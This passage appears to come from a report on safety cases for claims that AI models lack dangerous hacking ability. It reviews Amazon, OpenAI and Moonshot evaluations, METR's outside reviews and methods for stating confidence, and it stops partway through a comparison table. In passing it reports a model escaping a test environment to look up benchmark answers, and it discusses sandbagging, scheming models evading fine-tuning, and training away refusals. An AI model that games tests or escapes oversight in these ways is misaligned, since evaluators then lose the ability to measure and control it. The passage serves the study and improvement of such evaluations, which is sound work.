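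Lee and colleagues want every safety case to state what would trigger a review. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest triggers such as model updates, sudden jumps in test scores, changes in how the developer deploys the model, and new information about threats. They also want the case to state the model version, type of deployment and level of capability beyond which it no longer holds. For a cyber inability argument, a reasonable set of triggers might be:

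| What happens | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| The developer updates the model, or gives it new tools or memory | All the test scores |
| Someone publishes an agent or training method that makes similar models better at hacking | The scores, using the new method |
| The price of a run falls sharply | How many runs, and how long, each attacker can afford |
| A new open-weight model can do a step that this model fails | How well the two models do together |
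| The developer opens the model to more users or allows fine-tuning | The list of attackers and what they can do |
| Someone uses the model in a real attack, or a new method of attack appears | The attack scenarios |
| None of these happens before the review date | The whole case |

The developer should set numerical thresholds for these triggers before release, such as a halving of the price or a rise of five percentage points in a score, because afterwards it will have a commercial reason to see each change as too small to matter. It should also measure each change against the last full assessment, since otherwise a series of four-point rises would never trigger a review.

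The developer should also state in the case what happens to the model during a review, because the inability claim is in doubt until the review is finished. If a scheduled date triggered the review and the margin is still large, it is reasonable to leave the model fully available. If a real attack triggered it, the developer could restrict the model to vetted users until it has rerun the tests.

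## Reviewing the case and stating confidence in it

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and they recommend giving other people the job of refuting the case. The team that wrote it first looks for faults, for example by imagining that the case has failed and identifying the most likely reason. Colleagues who did not work on it then do the same, followed by outsiders such as government agencies, evaluation organisations or independent researchers. The developer repairs the case after each round.

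### A procedure for the reviewer

A reviewer could combine this advice with that of Goemans and colleagues in five steps:

1. Restate the claim in full, with the model version, the kind of release, the attacker and the target.
2. List every side-claim, and mark the ones that have no evidence.
3. Look for defeaters of all three kinds: signs that the claim is false, faults in the evidence, and reasons why sound evidence might still not support the claim.
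4. Read transcripts and rerun some of the tests.
5. Record each doubt that remains, how it could change the conclusion, and who has accepted it.

One part of the template covers the data analyst, the water company and finding vulnerabilities. In its made-up results, non-experts found 12% of the vulnerabilities without the model and 30% with it, while apprentices found 40%.

The full claim might be that version 1.2 of the model, offered through a public interface without fine-tuning, does not make a non-expert with $1,000 and several weeks as good as an apprentice at finding vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The word "uplift" has two meanings in the template. Near the top, the claim is that the model would not uplift attackers, which most readers would take to mean that it doesn't help them. Further down, uplift means only a rise to a higher tier. This model makes non-experts two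 and a half times as good, so the claim is true only in the second sense. Barrett and colleagues include such shifts in meaning in their checklist of defeaters. They also warn against circular evidence, such as a test whose designers assumed that AI models lack the ability in question.

The next step is to list the side-claims on the path from the test scores to the top of the cyber branch.

| Side-claim | Support that Goemans and colleagues suggest | A question for the reviewer |
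|---|---|---|
| Conventional and novel attacks cover all attacks | None, because it is true by definition | Do the definitions really leave no gap? |
| The developer chose the right attack scenarios | Outside research, or outside checks on the list | Which attackers are missing, and why? |
| The tasks and pass marks are adequate | Baseline experiments and expert opinion | Could a model fail the tasks and still help the analyst? |
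| Nothing else about the proxy matters | None | Did time limits or scoring rules affect the result? |
| The test set-ups cover how attackers would use the model | Expert opinion | Could the analyst download a better agent? |
| The testers drew out enough of the model's ability | Transcripts, documentation and fine-tuning results | Would a bigger budget raise the score? |
| Only lack of effort or sandbagging could make a test understate ability | None | Did the test itself work? |

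The last side-claim looks false as it stands. Meta's faulty crash detection lowered scores in CyberSecEval 2, and impossible tasks probably lower them in ExploitGym. Neither problem is sandbagging, and a tester could try very hard to get the model's best performance without noticing either. A reviewer should ask the developer to add a separate claim that the tests worked.

The reviewer could look for signs that the claim is false by giving a few data analysts the model, several weeks and a practice copy of a water company's network. If the analysts found vulnerabilities as reliably as apprentices do, that would be strong evidence against the claim. The reviewer could also challenge the inference by asking who chose the tasks and whether they already knew which ones the model would fail.

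Barrett and colleagues follow Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, in which an unresolved doubt, or "defeater", leaves the claim it affects and every claim above it unsupported. So one unanswered question about grading leaves "no unacceptable cyber risk" unsupported, though this doesn't make it false. The developer can show that the defeater is wrong or change the model or the argument. If the doubt is minor, the developer can record it as a remaining risk for somebody to accept. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with the doubts that are most likely to prove right and easiest to check.

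### Reading transcripts and rerunning tests

Transcripts are the best place to look for faults in the evidence, and the reviewer doesn't have to read them all. If 5% of the failed runs had a trivial cause, such as a broken tool, a reviewer who reads 60 randomly chosen failed runs has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of seeing at least one such failure. If only 1% did, the chance is about 45%.

The reviewer should draw the sample from a complete list of runs, which even the developer may not have. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into real systems during cyber tests. It found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff came across the set in August while assembling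 material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incidents as serious.

In the made-up example, the model working alone found 11 of the 50 vulnerabilities. Suppose the transcripts show that it located five more, but each run ended before it could submit its answer. Its score should have been 32% rather than 22%, which is still below the 40% pass mark. But if runs also ended too early for the non-experts who used the model, a similar correction would raise their score from 30% to 40%, and the developer would have to fix the fault and test again.

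For the rerun, the reviewer could pick ten failed tasks at random and try them with a different agent and a bigger token budget. Each task the model now solves shows an ability that the developer's tests missed. If it solves none, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence only that the model could solve fewer than about 26% of the failed tasks. Testing the model on a few new tasks that the developer has never seen would also be useful.

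The reviewer then has to judge how much the results add to what people already believed. One measure that Barrett and colleagues describe is the change in confidence:

P(C | E) − P(C)

P(C) is confidence in the claim before seeing the evidence, and P(C | E) is confidence after seeing it. Suppose a sceptical reviewer is 70% confident that a model is harmless, and becomes 98% confident after it fails a well-chosen set of tasks, a gain of 28 percentage points. Another reviewer is 97% confident from the start, and becomes 98.6% confident after the model fails some barely relevant cryptography puzzles. The second reviewer ends up more confident on much worse evidence, so a safety case should report both P(C) and P(C | E).

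### How doubts add up

Confidence in a claim about risk is different from the risk itself. A reviewer who is 95% confident that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk thinks there is a 5% chance that the risk is unacceptable. That isn't a 5% chance of catastrophe, because the risk might be only slightly above the acceptable level.

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence for a fragment of the template, the plan to take a model offline within seven days of a novel attack. It has seven components: three claims about detecting the attack, revising the case and shutting down the model, three side-claims linking those claims to their evidence, and the assumption that no time passes between the steps. The plan works only if all seven hold. If they are independent and each has probability p, confidence in the plan is p⁷. To reach 95%, the developer needs

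p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

Since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952, the developer has to be about 99.3% sure of every component, including that managers would withdraw a profitable product. Barrett and colleagues think reaching that level would be extremely difficult for any of the claims.

They also used a more cautious method, called the sum of doubts. It adds up the chance that each component is false and subtracts the total from 1:

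1 − 7 × (1 − 0.993) = 1 − 0.049 = 0.951

Barrett and colleagues write that both methods assume independence, but subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives a valid minimum for confidence even without that assumption. This is because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. But the minimum can be too low to be useful. With the illustrative figures for the seven-day plan, the doubts add up to more than 1, so the minimum is zero, while multiplying gives about 0.2.

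A whole safety case has many more components than this fragment.

| Components | Confidence in each | Overall, by multiplying | Overall, by sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 7 | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 7 | 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 74% | 70% |
| 30 | 99.83% | 95% | 95% |

If an argument has 30 independent components and we are 99% sure of each, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one is wrong. But components are rarely independent in practice. The same team and budget might be responsible for detecting attacks, revising the case and shutting down the model, so if one of these fails, the others probably will too. If all 30 components hold or fail together, overall confidence is 99%. Depending on how the components are related, it could be anywhere from 70% to 99%, a range too wide to be useful in deciding whether to release a model.

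A lower calculated total may also just mean that the developer wrote down more of its assumptions. If a developer notices a hidden assumption and adds it to the case with 98% confidence, the total falls, even though the developer has now stated the argument more honestly. Bloomfield and Rushby allow people to adjust the figures by hand to compensate, but such adjustments are subjective.

### Several lines of evidence for one claim

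Confidence in a claim is higher when any one of several lines of support would be enough to establish it. If two independent lines of evidence each establish the claim with 90% confidence, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so overall confidence is 99%.

In the worked example, the model has to be too weak at both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If the developer is 90% confident of each, and the two are independent, it is 81% confident of both. The developer could rewrite this part of the template to cover only an analyst with neither skill. That attacker needs help with both, so the model only has to fall short at one, and confidence rises to 99%. This narrower argument would not cover an attacker who already had one of the skills or could get it from another model.

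Two tests are seldom independent, though. In the earlier example, a harmless model fails the test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 5% of the time, so one failure lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 30% to about 2%. A failure on a second, independent test of the same quality lowers it to 0.13%. But if three percentage points of the dangerous model's 5% failure rate come from a weak scaffold used in both tests, the second failure lowers the chance only to 1.6%.

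Running more tasks with the same agent is therefore a poor second line of evidence. An experiment with human volunteers, or tests by an outside team with its own agent, would be better because each would tend to go wrong for different reasons than the original tests.

### Fifty simulated experts

All these calculations need probabilities, which Barrett and colleagues tried to get with the Delphi method. In this method, experts make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. As the experts, they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 40 roles such as macroeconomist and technology futurist. They ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates came close together. The final average gave more weight to instances whose answers changed least between rounds.

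The panel estimated the chance that each of the template's eight defeaters would stand.

| Defeater | Estimated chance that it stands |
|---|---|
| Attackers have better training data than the testers | 73% |
| Cyber risks develop faster than monitoring can catch them | 71% |
| Serious attack methods stay secret | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real abilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
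| Evaluators choose tasks under commercial pressure | 66% |
| Testers cannot see how others have improved similar models | 62% |
| A scheming model gets round fine-tuning | 19% |

These figures deserve very little weight. If they were right and the defeaters were independent, the chance that none of the defeaters held would be about 1 in 3,700, so an inability argument would almost certainly fail.

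Fifty instances of one model have the same knowledge and make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people. Barrett and colleagues ran the whole process ten times, and the averages usually varied by only four to seven percentage points, which shows that the method is repeatable but not that it is accurate.

They tested the panel on 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and it was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, meaning that its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. But each of those questions had a definite yes or no answer. The claim that "developers are disincentivized from shutdowns" doesn't, so nobody can check the panel's 67% against an outcome. Developers plainly have reasons to keep a product online, but that doesn't establish whether a particular company would refuse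 to withdraw a dangerous model.

The estimate for scheming is also out of date, because GPT-4o-mini's knowledge cutoff was October 2023, before most of the evidence that models can recognise tests and change their behaviour. The other seven figures are too close together to help a developer much in deciding which doubt to address first. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to address most of these defeaters with more work on the safety case, and they think a panel of both human experts and models would do better.

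### Objections to safety cases in general

Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the Nimrod accident found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated writing the case as paperwork. An AI company whose previous models caused no disasters could easily make the same assumption about its next one. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects more generally that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wants engineers to look for ways it could be unsafe instead.

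Barrett and colleagues accept that the people who write the case will be biased, so they propose appointing reviewers with the opposite bias, much as a court hears from both a defence lawyer and a prosecutor. They mention an outside review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of launching a missile by accident. Someone involved in the review partly credited the reviewers' different mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

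This is a good answer if the reviewers have enough time, access and independence. The court analogy is a little generous, because an AI company may choose its own prosecutor and decide what evidence the prosecutor sees. A reviewer who reads only the developer's argument may also miss dangers the developer never thought of. Reviewers could answer Leveson's objection more fully by writing their own list of attack scenarios before reading the developer's.

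Putting numbers on confidence has drawn separate criticism. Barrett and colleagues cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who concluded that the methods for doing so need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Supporters had mostly illustrated the methods with examples and had seldom tested them through experiments or historical studies. Some of the methods could also give implausible results. Barrett and colleagues also cite a study based on interviews with 19 safety practitioners about how they gain confidence in a safety case. Thirteen had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view.

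Bloomfield and Rushby expect their method to avoid these criticisms, because people apply it only after judging the argument sound, and because it errs towards caution. Even so, they say the absolute figures mean little and people should use them mainly for comparisons. So a developer might reasonably use rough probabilities to decide which doubt to investigate next, but telling executives that the case is "95% certain" would be misleading. A short list of the main remaining doubts, and what would happen if each proved right, would help them more.

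### What outside reviewers can see and do today

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outside reviewer can currently do, although they concern misalignment and automated research, not cyber misuse. METR has also worked with Google, Meta and OpenAI, which took part alongside Anthropic in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument on misalignment as numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. The first claim, an inability claim, is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation is that those capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

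In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had argued, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement that the risk was low could therefore lapse as soon as Anthropic's models become more capable.

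Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The internal version contained examples withheld from the public, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which a careful reader of the published report alone could not have discovered.

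An earlier review by METR (2026) is a useful model because it judges the claim and the argument for it separately. It examined Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey used as evidence. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. This kind of evidence isn't available when someone is deciding whether to release a model.

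Outside testing also has limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through Anthropic's public-style programming interface, but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few hard tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely on past trends and some extra information from Anthropic to reach that judgment.

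Reviewers' access improved that autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators need expertise and must be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate. METR used extensive private data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

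According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and to say when its findings depended on redacted material. Readers therefore knew that evidence was missing, but had to trust METR's reading of it.

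Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should ask for as little of this trust as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that evaluators should publish their evidence and methods so that outsiders can tell the rigorous evaluators from the friendly ones. She also thinks that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, and that outsiders should spend more of their effort producing new evidence. Cotra is writing about loss of control over AI, and her complaint about vagueness applies less to a cyber inability argument that names its tasks and pass marks, because another team can run the same tests.

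Full publication would be harder for cyber tests because a transcript may contain a working exploit for software that people still use. A reviewer could withhold those details and still publish the scores, the number of runs, the token budgets and the share of failures that had a trivial cause. To do this, the reviewer would need a version of the model without safeguards, the complete list of runs, and permission to say what the developer had refused to show.

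## Three published inability arguments examined

Amazon, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot have each published hacking tests when releasing a model. None set out a tree of claims like the template's, so a reviewer has to reconstruct each argument before looking for faults. Amazon's argument covers a model that stays on the company's computers. OpenAI and Moonshot published their models' weights, so their arguments also have to cover whatever other people do with them.

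### Amazon's Nova Premier

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Nova Premier, Amazon's most capable model in mid-2025, was safe for public release. For hacking, this meant that the model was below the critical threshold in Amazon's safety framework. The paper does not state this threshold, but the framework sets it at material uplift for someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. The claim is therefore that Nova Premier would not give such a person much more help than public research and tools already do.

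The automated tests consisted of public questions about security and the 40 capture-the-flag tasks in Cybench. Nova Premier did clearly better on the questions than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but no better on the tasks. Krishna and colleagues inferred that the model's extra knowledge had not made it more capable of real attacks.

Nova Pro's score is a poor pass mark. Matching it would not show that Nova Premier was safe unless Nova Pro was safe too and the tasks covered everything that mattered. The threshold is about help for a person, but Nova Premier attempted the tasks alone, and Amazon had no human baseline for them. Amazon also counted only tasks it solved "in a single response". This may mean a single attempt rather than a single message, since the transcripts show the model running commands, but an attacker could try again either way.

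A bigger problem is that Amazon left its content filters on. One task required the model to get past restrictions on how a Python program loads stored data. The model described the right attack, but a filter stopped it before it wrote the working code. On the cryptography tasks, it often planned a solution but did not finish it. Krishna and colleagues attributed this to "alignment-driven behavior rather than a gap in technical knowledge".

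If that explanation is right, those failures are not evidence of inability. Safety training may have stopped the model from finishing tasks it was capable of, and an attacker might get around that training with a cleverly worded prompt. The failures do support the argument if the model lacked the ability to finish the tasks. Amazon could have checked by rerunning them without the filters, on a version trained not to refuse.

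Suppose the model solved 6 of the 40 tasks, failed 24 for ordinary reasons, and stopped short on the other 10 because of filters or safety training. It might then really be able to solve between 6 and 16 tasks, or 15% to 40%. If the pass mark were 30%, nobody could say whether it had passed. Krishna and colleagues do not say how many failures had each cause, so these numbers are invented.

Amazon's security teams tested the model by hand. They tried to get it to write malware that would evade detection, and gave it old versions of open-source programs to see whether it could find flaws that developers had since fixed. The second test is well designed, because the testers knew there were flaws to find. But Krishna and colleagues don't say how many the model found. They write that it had "capable guardrails", because it declined or set off a filter when the conversation turned to advanced evasion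 methods.

That is an argument from safeguards. It could work for a model that Amazon can monitor, but it needs evidence that people can't get past the safeguards, and some of Amazon's other results suggest that they could. In a test of biological knowledge, the model answered 61% of the questions that experts had marked as ones it should definitely not answer.

Outside organisations reviewed Amazon's work on biological and similar weapons and on automated AI research, but not its work on hacking. METR reviewed the AI research tests, noticed that filters had been running during some of them, and recommended repeating some of the tests with the safeguards off. Repeating the cyber tests this way was even more important, because a filter had visibly changed one of their results.

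The weakest step is elicitation, because the published evidence doesn't show whether Nova Premier failed tasks for lack of ability or because Amazon had stopped it from doing them. The model may well have been too weak at hacking to be dangerous, and some of its failures do look like a lack of ability. For example, it recognised a memory flaw in a program written in Rust but never produced a working exploit.

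Amazon tested a later model more thoroughly. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli et al., 2026) describes an agent with standard hacking tools that attempted exercises from Hack The Box, a commercial training platform. Some of the exercises were private, so the model could not have seen the solutions. The agent first worked alone, then got extra information on the exercises it had failed, and finally worked with a person. This is close to the range of set-ups specified in the template.

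The results are harder to use. Krishna and colleagues report a marginal improvement, "within 10% of human baseline", in tests of cloud security, but they don't say how many exercises there were or who the humans were. They also describe the threshold in two ways, as help for a "non-expert" and as help for "moderately skilled actors". A model could be very useful to moderately skilled actors but useless to non-experts, and so pass under one description and fail under the other. Again, no outside organisation reviewed the cyber work. The tests of Nova 2.0 Lite were better than those of Nova Premier, but the published case for it isn't much stronger.

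### OpenAI's gpt-oss

Before gpt-oss, developers releasing open-weight models usually estimated the possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusals can't support an inability argument for an open-weight model, because anyone with the files can train them away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before publishing the weights, OpenAI trained away gpt-oss's refusals and then trained the model to be as good at hacking as they could make it.

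OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could improve gpt-oss but could not build a model of that quality from scratch. OpenAI has more skill and better tools than nearly anyone who fits this description, so its own attempt to improve the model should be at least as good as most attackers' attempts at the time.

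Wallace and colleagues trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without making the model less capable. They also trained it to hack better, using reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag tasks, with a terminal and a web browser. They kept the hardest tasks, from professional contests, for the final test. They also tested the model on five small cyber ranges, four of which they rated easy and one medium.

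After the extra training, scores on the professional tasks rose only slightly, by an amount that could have been chance, and every version of gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's o3 model. No model completed any of the ranges without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried copying successful solutions from a stronger model and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next actions, but none of these methods added more than four percentage points.

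They then estimated how far an attacker could get by trying again and again. They fitted their results to this curve:

share of tasks solved in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of one attempt, and α accounts for attempts that tend to fail for the same reason. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts count as only 10 independent ones, so a model with a 10% success rate would solve about 65% of the tasks instead of nearly all of them. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional tasks. Someone searching open-source code on their own computer might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live network so many failures would probably expose the attacker.

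OpenAI trained gpt-oss further before testing it, and the model still failed. Because the further-trained model is close to what an attacker would use, this is much better evidence than a test of the released model. If only the released model had failed, a critic could have said that a little training would fix that.

The improvement may have been small because the model was already near its limit, since OpenAI had trained it extensively to work as an agent, or because the extra training was poor. Wallace and colleagues admit that their data was fairly small and had no examples of real zero-days. The same approach did raise the model's scores in biology, so it can work, but most of that improvement came from ending refusals and adding web browsing. Neither helped with hacking, because the model had never refused the hacking tests and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

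### What a comparison with o3 leaves open

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 instead of setting a pass mark. The company had already judged that o3 was below its High threshold for hacking, so a weaker model should be below it too. Wallace and colleagues gave extra hacking training to gpt-oss but not to o3, so the comparison favoured gpt-oss. Because gpt-oss still performed worse, they could be fairly confident that it was the weaker model.

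But if OpenAI was wrong about o3, it was probably wrong about gpt-oss for the same reason. The comparison also assumes that a model with a lower total score is less dangerous, but that model might still be better at one skill that a particular attacker lacks.

Comparing the model with o3 doesn't help on the ranges, because o3 also scored zero. The model's zero is still useful evidence. Wallace and colleagues expected a security professional to be able to complete all five ranges, so a model that completes none probably lacks something it would need to carry out an attack alone. But five ranges are a small sample. If they were drawn at random from a set of similar networks, the model might still be able to complete up to 45% of those networks (1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45).

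For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, but for hacking they compared it only with o3. Because o3 was a closed model, a comparison with other open-weight models would have better measured what the release added. They concluded that the release added little risk in either field, but for hacking that conclusion goes beyond what they measured.

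They also warn that small increases can add up over a series of open releases, so a developer has to consider the total risk too.

The argument's weakest step is the assumption that attackers would not build much better agents. Most of the failures were not specific to hacking. The model misjudged how long commands would take, had trouble with its tools and gave up too early on good ideas. A better scaffold might fix these problems, and Wallace and colleagues say their own was simple. A result from August 2025 therefore needed a large margin to remain valid in 2026. OpenAI also ran all the cyber tests itself, although an outside organisation, SecureBio, helped to test the model's knowledge of biology.

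### Kimi K3 in July 2026

The British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 after it went online but before the company had published its weights. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking. The top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). These results could easily have been used as an inability argument.

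K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. But one of K3's ten runs completed the whole attack, which was enough for NIST to conclude that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once someone had given it a way in. So K3 had an ability that an inability argument would have had to rule out, even though it was far behind the best models.

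Its result on exploits shows how much can depend on the choice of target. K3 never ran its own code in the 41 ExploitBench tries. If those were a random sample of the flaws that matter to attackers, its success rate would probably be below about 7%. But K3 solved 33.3% of Moonshot's own exploit test, which also required the model to run its own code on the target. ExploitBench uses only flaws in a browser engine, while Moonshot's test includes other software, such as the Linux kernel, and gives the model a short hint. A developer that relied on ExploitBench alone could have concluded that K3 could not take control of a machine, when it could do so fairly often on other software.

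K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the institutes knew that refusals had not lowered its scores. However, they ran fewer tests than usual because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they rated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that in August K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A low exploit score therefore did not guarantee that K3 would stay inside a test environment.

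### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing training material

In October 2026, Moonshot announced an improved version, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to do tasks well. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as Moonshot increased this training. The company traced the rise to security material in its general data and security exercises among its reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

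Moonshot then compared that version with one trained on everything. In the test, the model gets a program's source code, the finished program and a hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to take control, with the program's normal protections switched on.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
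| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |

Few developers publish this kind of comparison, which is useful because it isolates the effect of removing the security material. The new training raised the score by 57.2 points over K3 with that material and by 47.7 points without it, so removing it prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

An attacker could probably make up the difference with more attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the released model would solve about 96% of them in six attempts (1 − 0.19²), which is more than the other version solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, the missing material might do more to increase the number of attempts an attacker needs than to prevent an attack.

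Moonshot compared the model with others rather than claiming it was too weak to be dangerous. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also stated that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and argued that open models help more organisations find flaws in their own software. The 9.5 points matter more to this comparison than to an inability argument, because K3.1 Pro came second on this test but, with the security material, would have beaten DeepSeek's model.

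In December, AISI tested the published model on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than its earlier ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. No open-weight model had reached this level before, and K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks.

One of the new ranges, Doing Life, simulates a small company that follows basic security advice. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) describes antivirus software on every machine and restrictions on weaker ways of logging in. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026), K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 tries and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Ten tries are too few to show which model is better, because a true success rate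 anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly produce three successes. But three successes are enough to disprove a claim that K3.1 Pro can't break into such a network. Faisal puts the cost of a successful run at about $42, well within the data analyst's $1,000.

AISI's results partly support Moonshot. Neither model could finish Zero Energy, which OpenAI's two Astra models had solved, so K3.1 Pro did not extend the frontier. AISI also found that the gap between open and closed models had stayed about the same. But the frontier had moved a long way since 2025, so a model several months behind it can still be capable of attacking companies, and nobody can withdraw K3.1 Pro.

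Moonshot's argument had more outside testing than Amazon's or OpenAI's. Its weakest step is the threshold, because Moonshot set no level of hacking ability at which it would have kept the weights private. Even a very capable model could have met Moonshot's standard if someone else had a more capable one.

### Whether removing data can support an inability claim

Removing training data has an advantage over training a model to refuse. A model that refuses may still have the ability, and in one experiment on hidden abilities, a single worked example restored full performance. If a model never learned a skill, an attacker has to teach it, which takes more data and computing. Wallace and colleagues cite *Deep ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), which argues that filtering the early training data makes an open model's safeguards harder to undo.

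Removing dangerous material from training may work better for biology than for hacking. A model can't easily work out an obscure laboratory fact that it has never read, but much of hacking consists of reading code, noticing mistakes and testing ideas, which any good programming model learns to do. K3.1 Pro's hacking score rose from 33.3% to 81% during training from which Moonshot had removed the security material. To prevent this, Moonshot would probably have had to remove much of the programming material too, which would have made the model much less useful.

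Filtering doesn't always have a clear effect even in biology. OpenAI had cut some of the biology data for gpt-oss by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which has similar general capability and did not have its data cut this way, and found no clear difference in their biology scores. They saw a possible benefit in this, since an attacker might gain little by restoring data whose removal made so little difference. But they also list restoring the filtered documents among the methods that might have made their model more dangerous.

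K3 may be a case of accidental filtering. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training one model on another's output, may explain why K3 was weak at hacking. If so, its weakness in July came from a gap in its training, which can be fixed quickly. Three months later, Moonshot had a version of K3 that was much better at hacking.

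An attacker who wanted to restore the ability to K3.1 Pro would start with a model that already solves 81% of the tasks. The missing material came from the later stages of training, which cost the least to repeat, and public write-ups of old flaws could replace some of it. The attacker might not even need to train the model, since an agent can read a write-up while it works. A determined group could therefore probably recover at least part of the 9.5 points, though repeating Moonshot's reinforcement learning on such a large model would be expensive.

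Moonshot could measure this by training the released model on the removed material and recording how much training it takes to return to 90.5%. If that much training is within the budget of an attacker on its list, the safety case should use 90.5% as the model's score, because the attacker could reach it. If the score barely rises after a serious attempt, Moonshot can reasonably use the lower score.

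Removing data can support an inability claim because it gives a reason to expect that a model which fails the tests will also fail at similar attacks outside them. It can't replace the tests, which the model must still fail both before and after someone has tried to teach it the missing skill. K3.1 Pro passed most of Moonshot's test even with the material removed, so whether the ability could be restored hardly affects the conclusion for this model.

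The table sets the arguments for the three models against the steps of the template.

| Step | Nova Premier | gpt-oss | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
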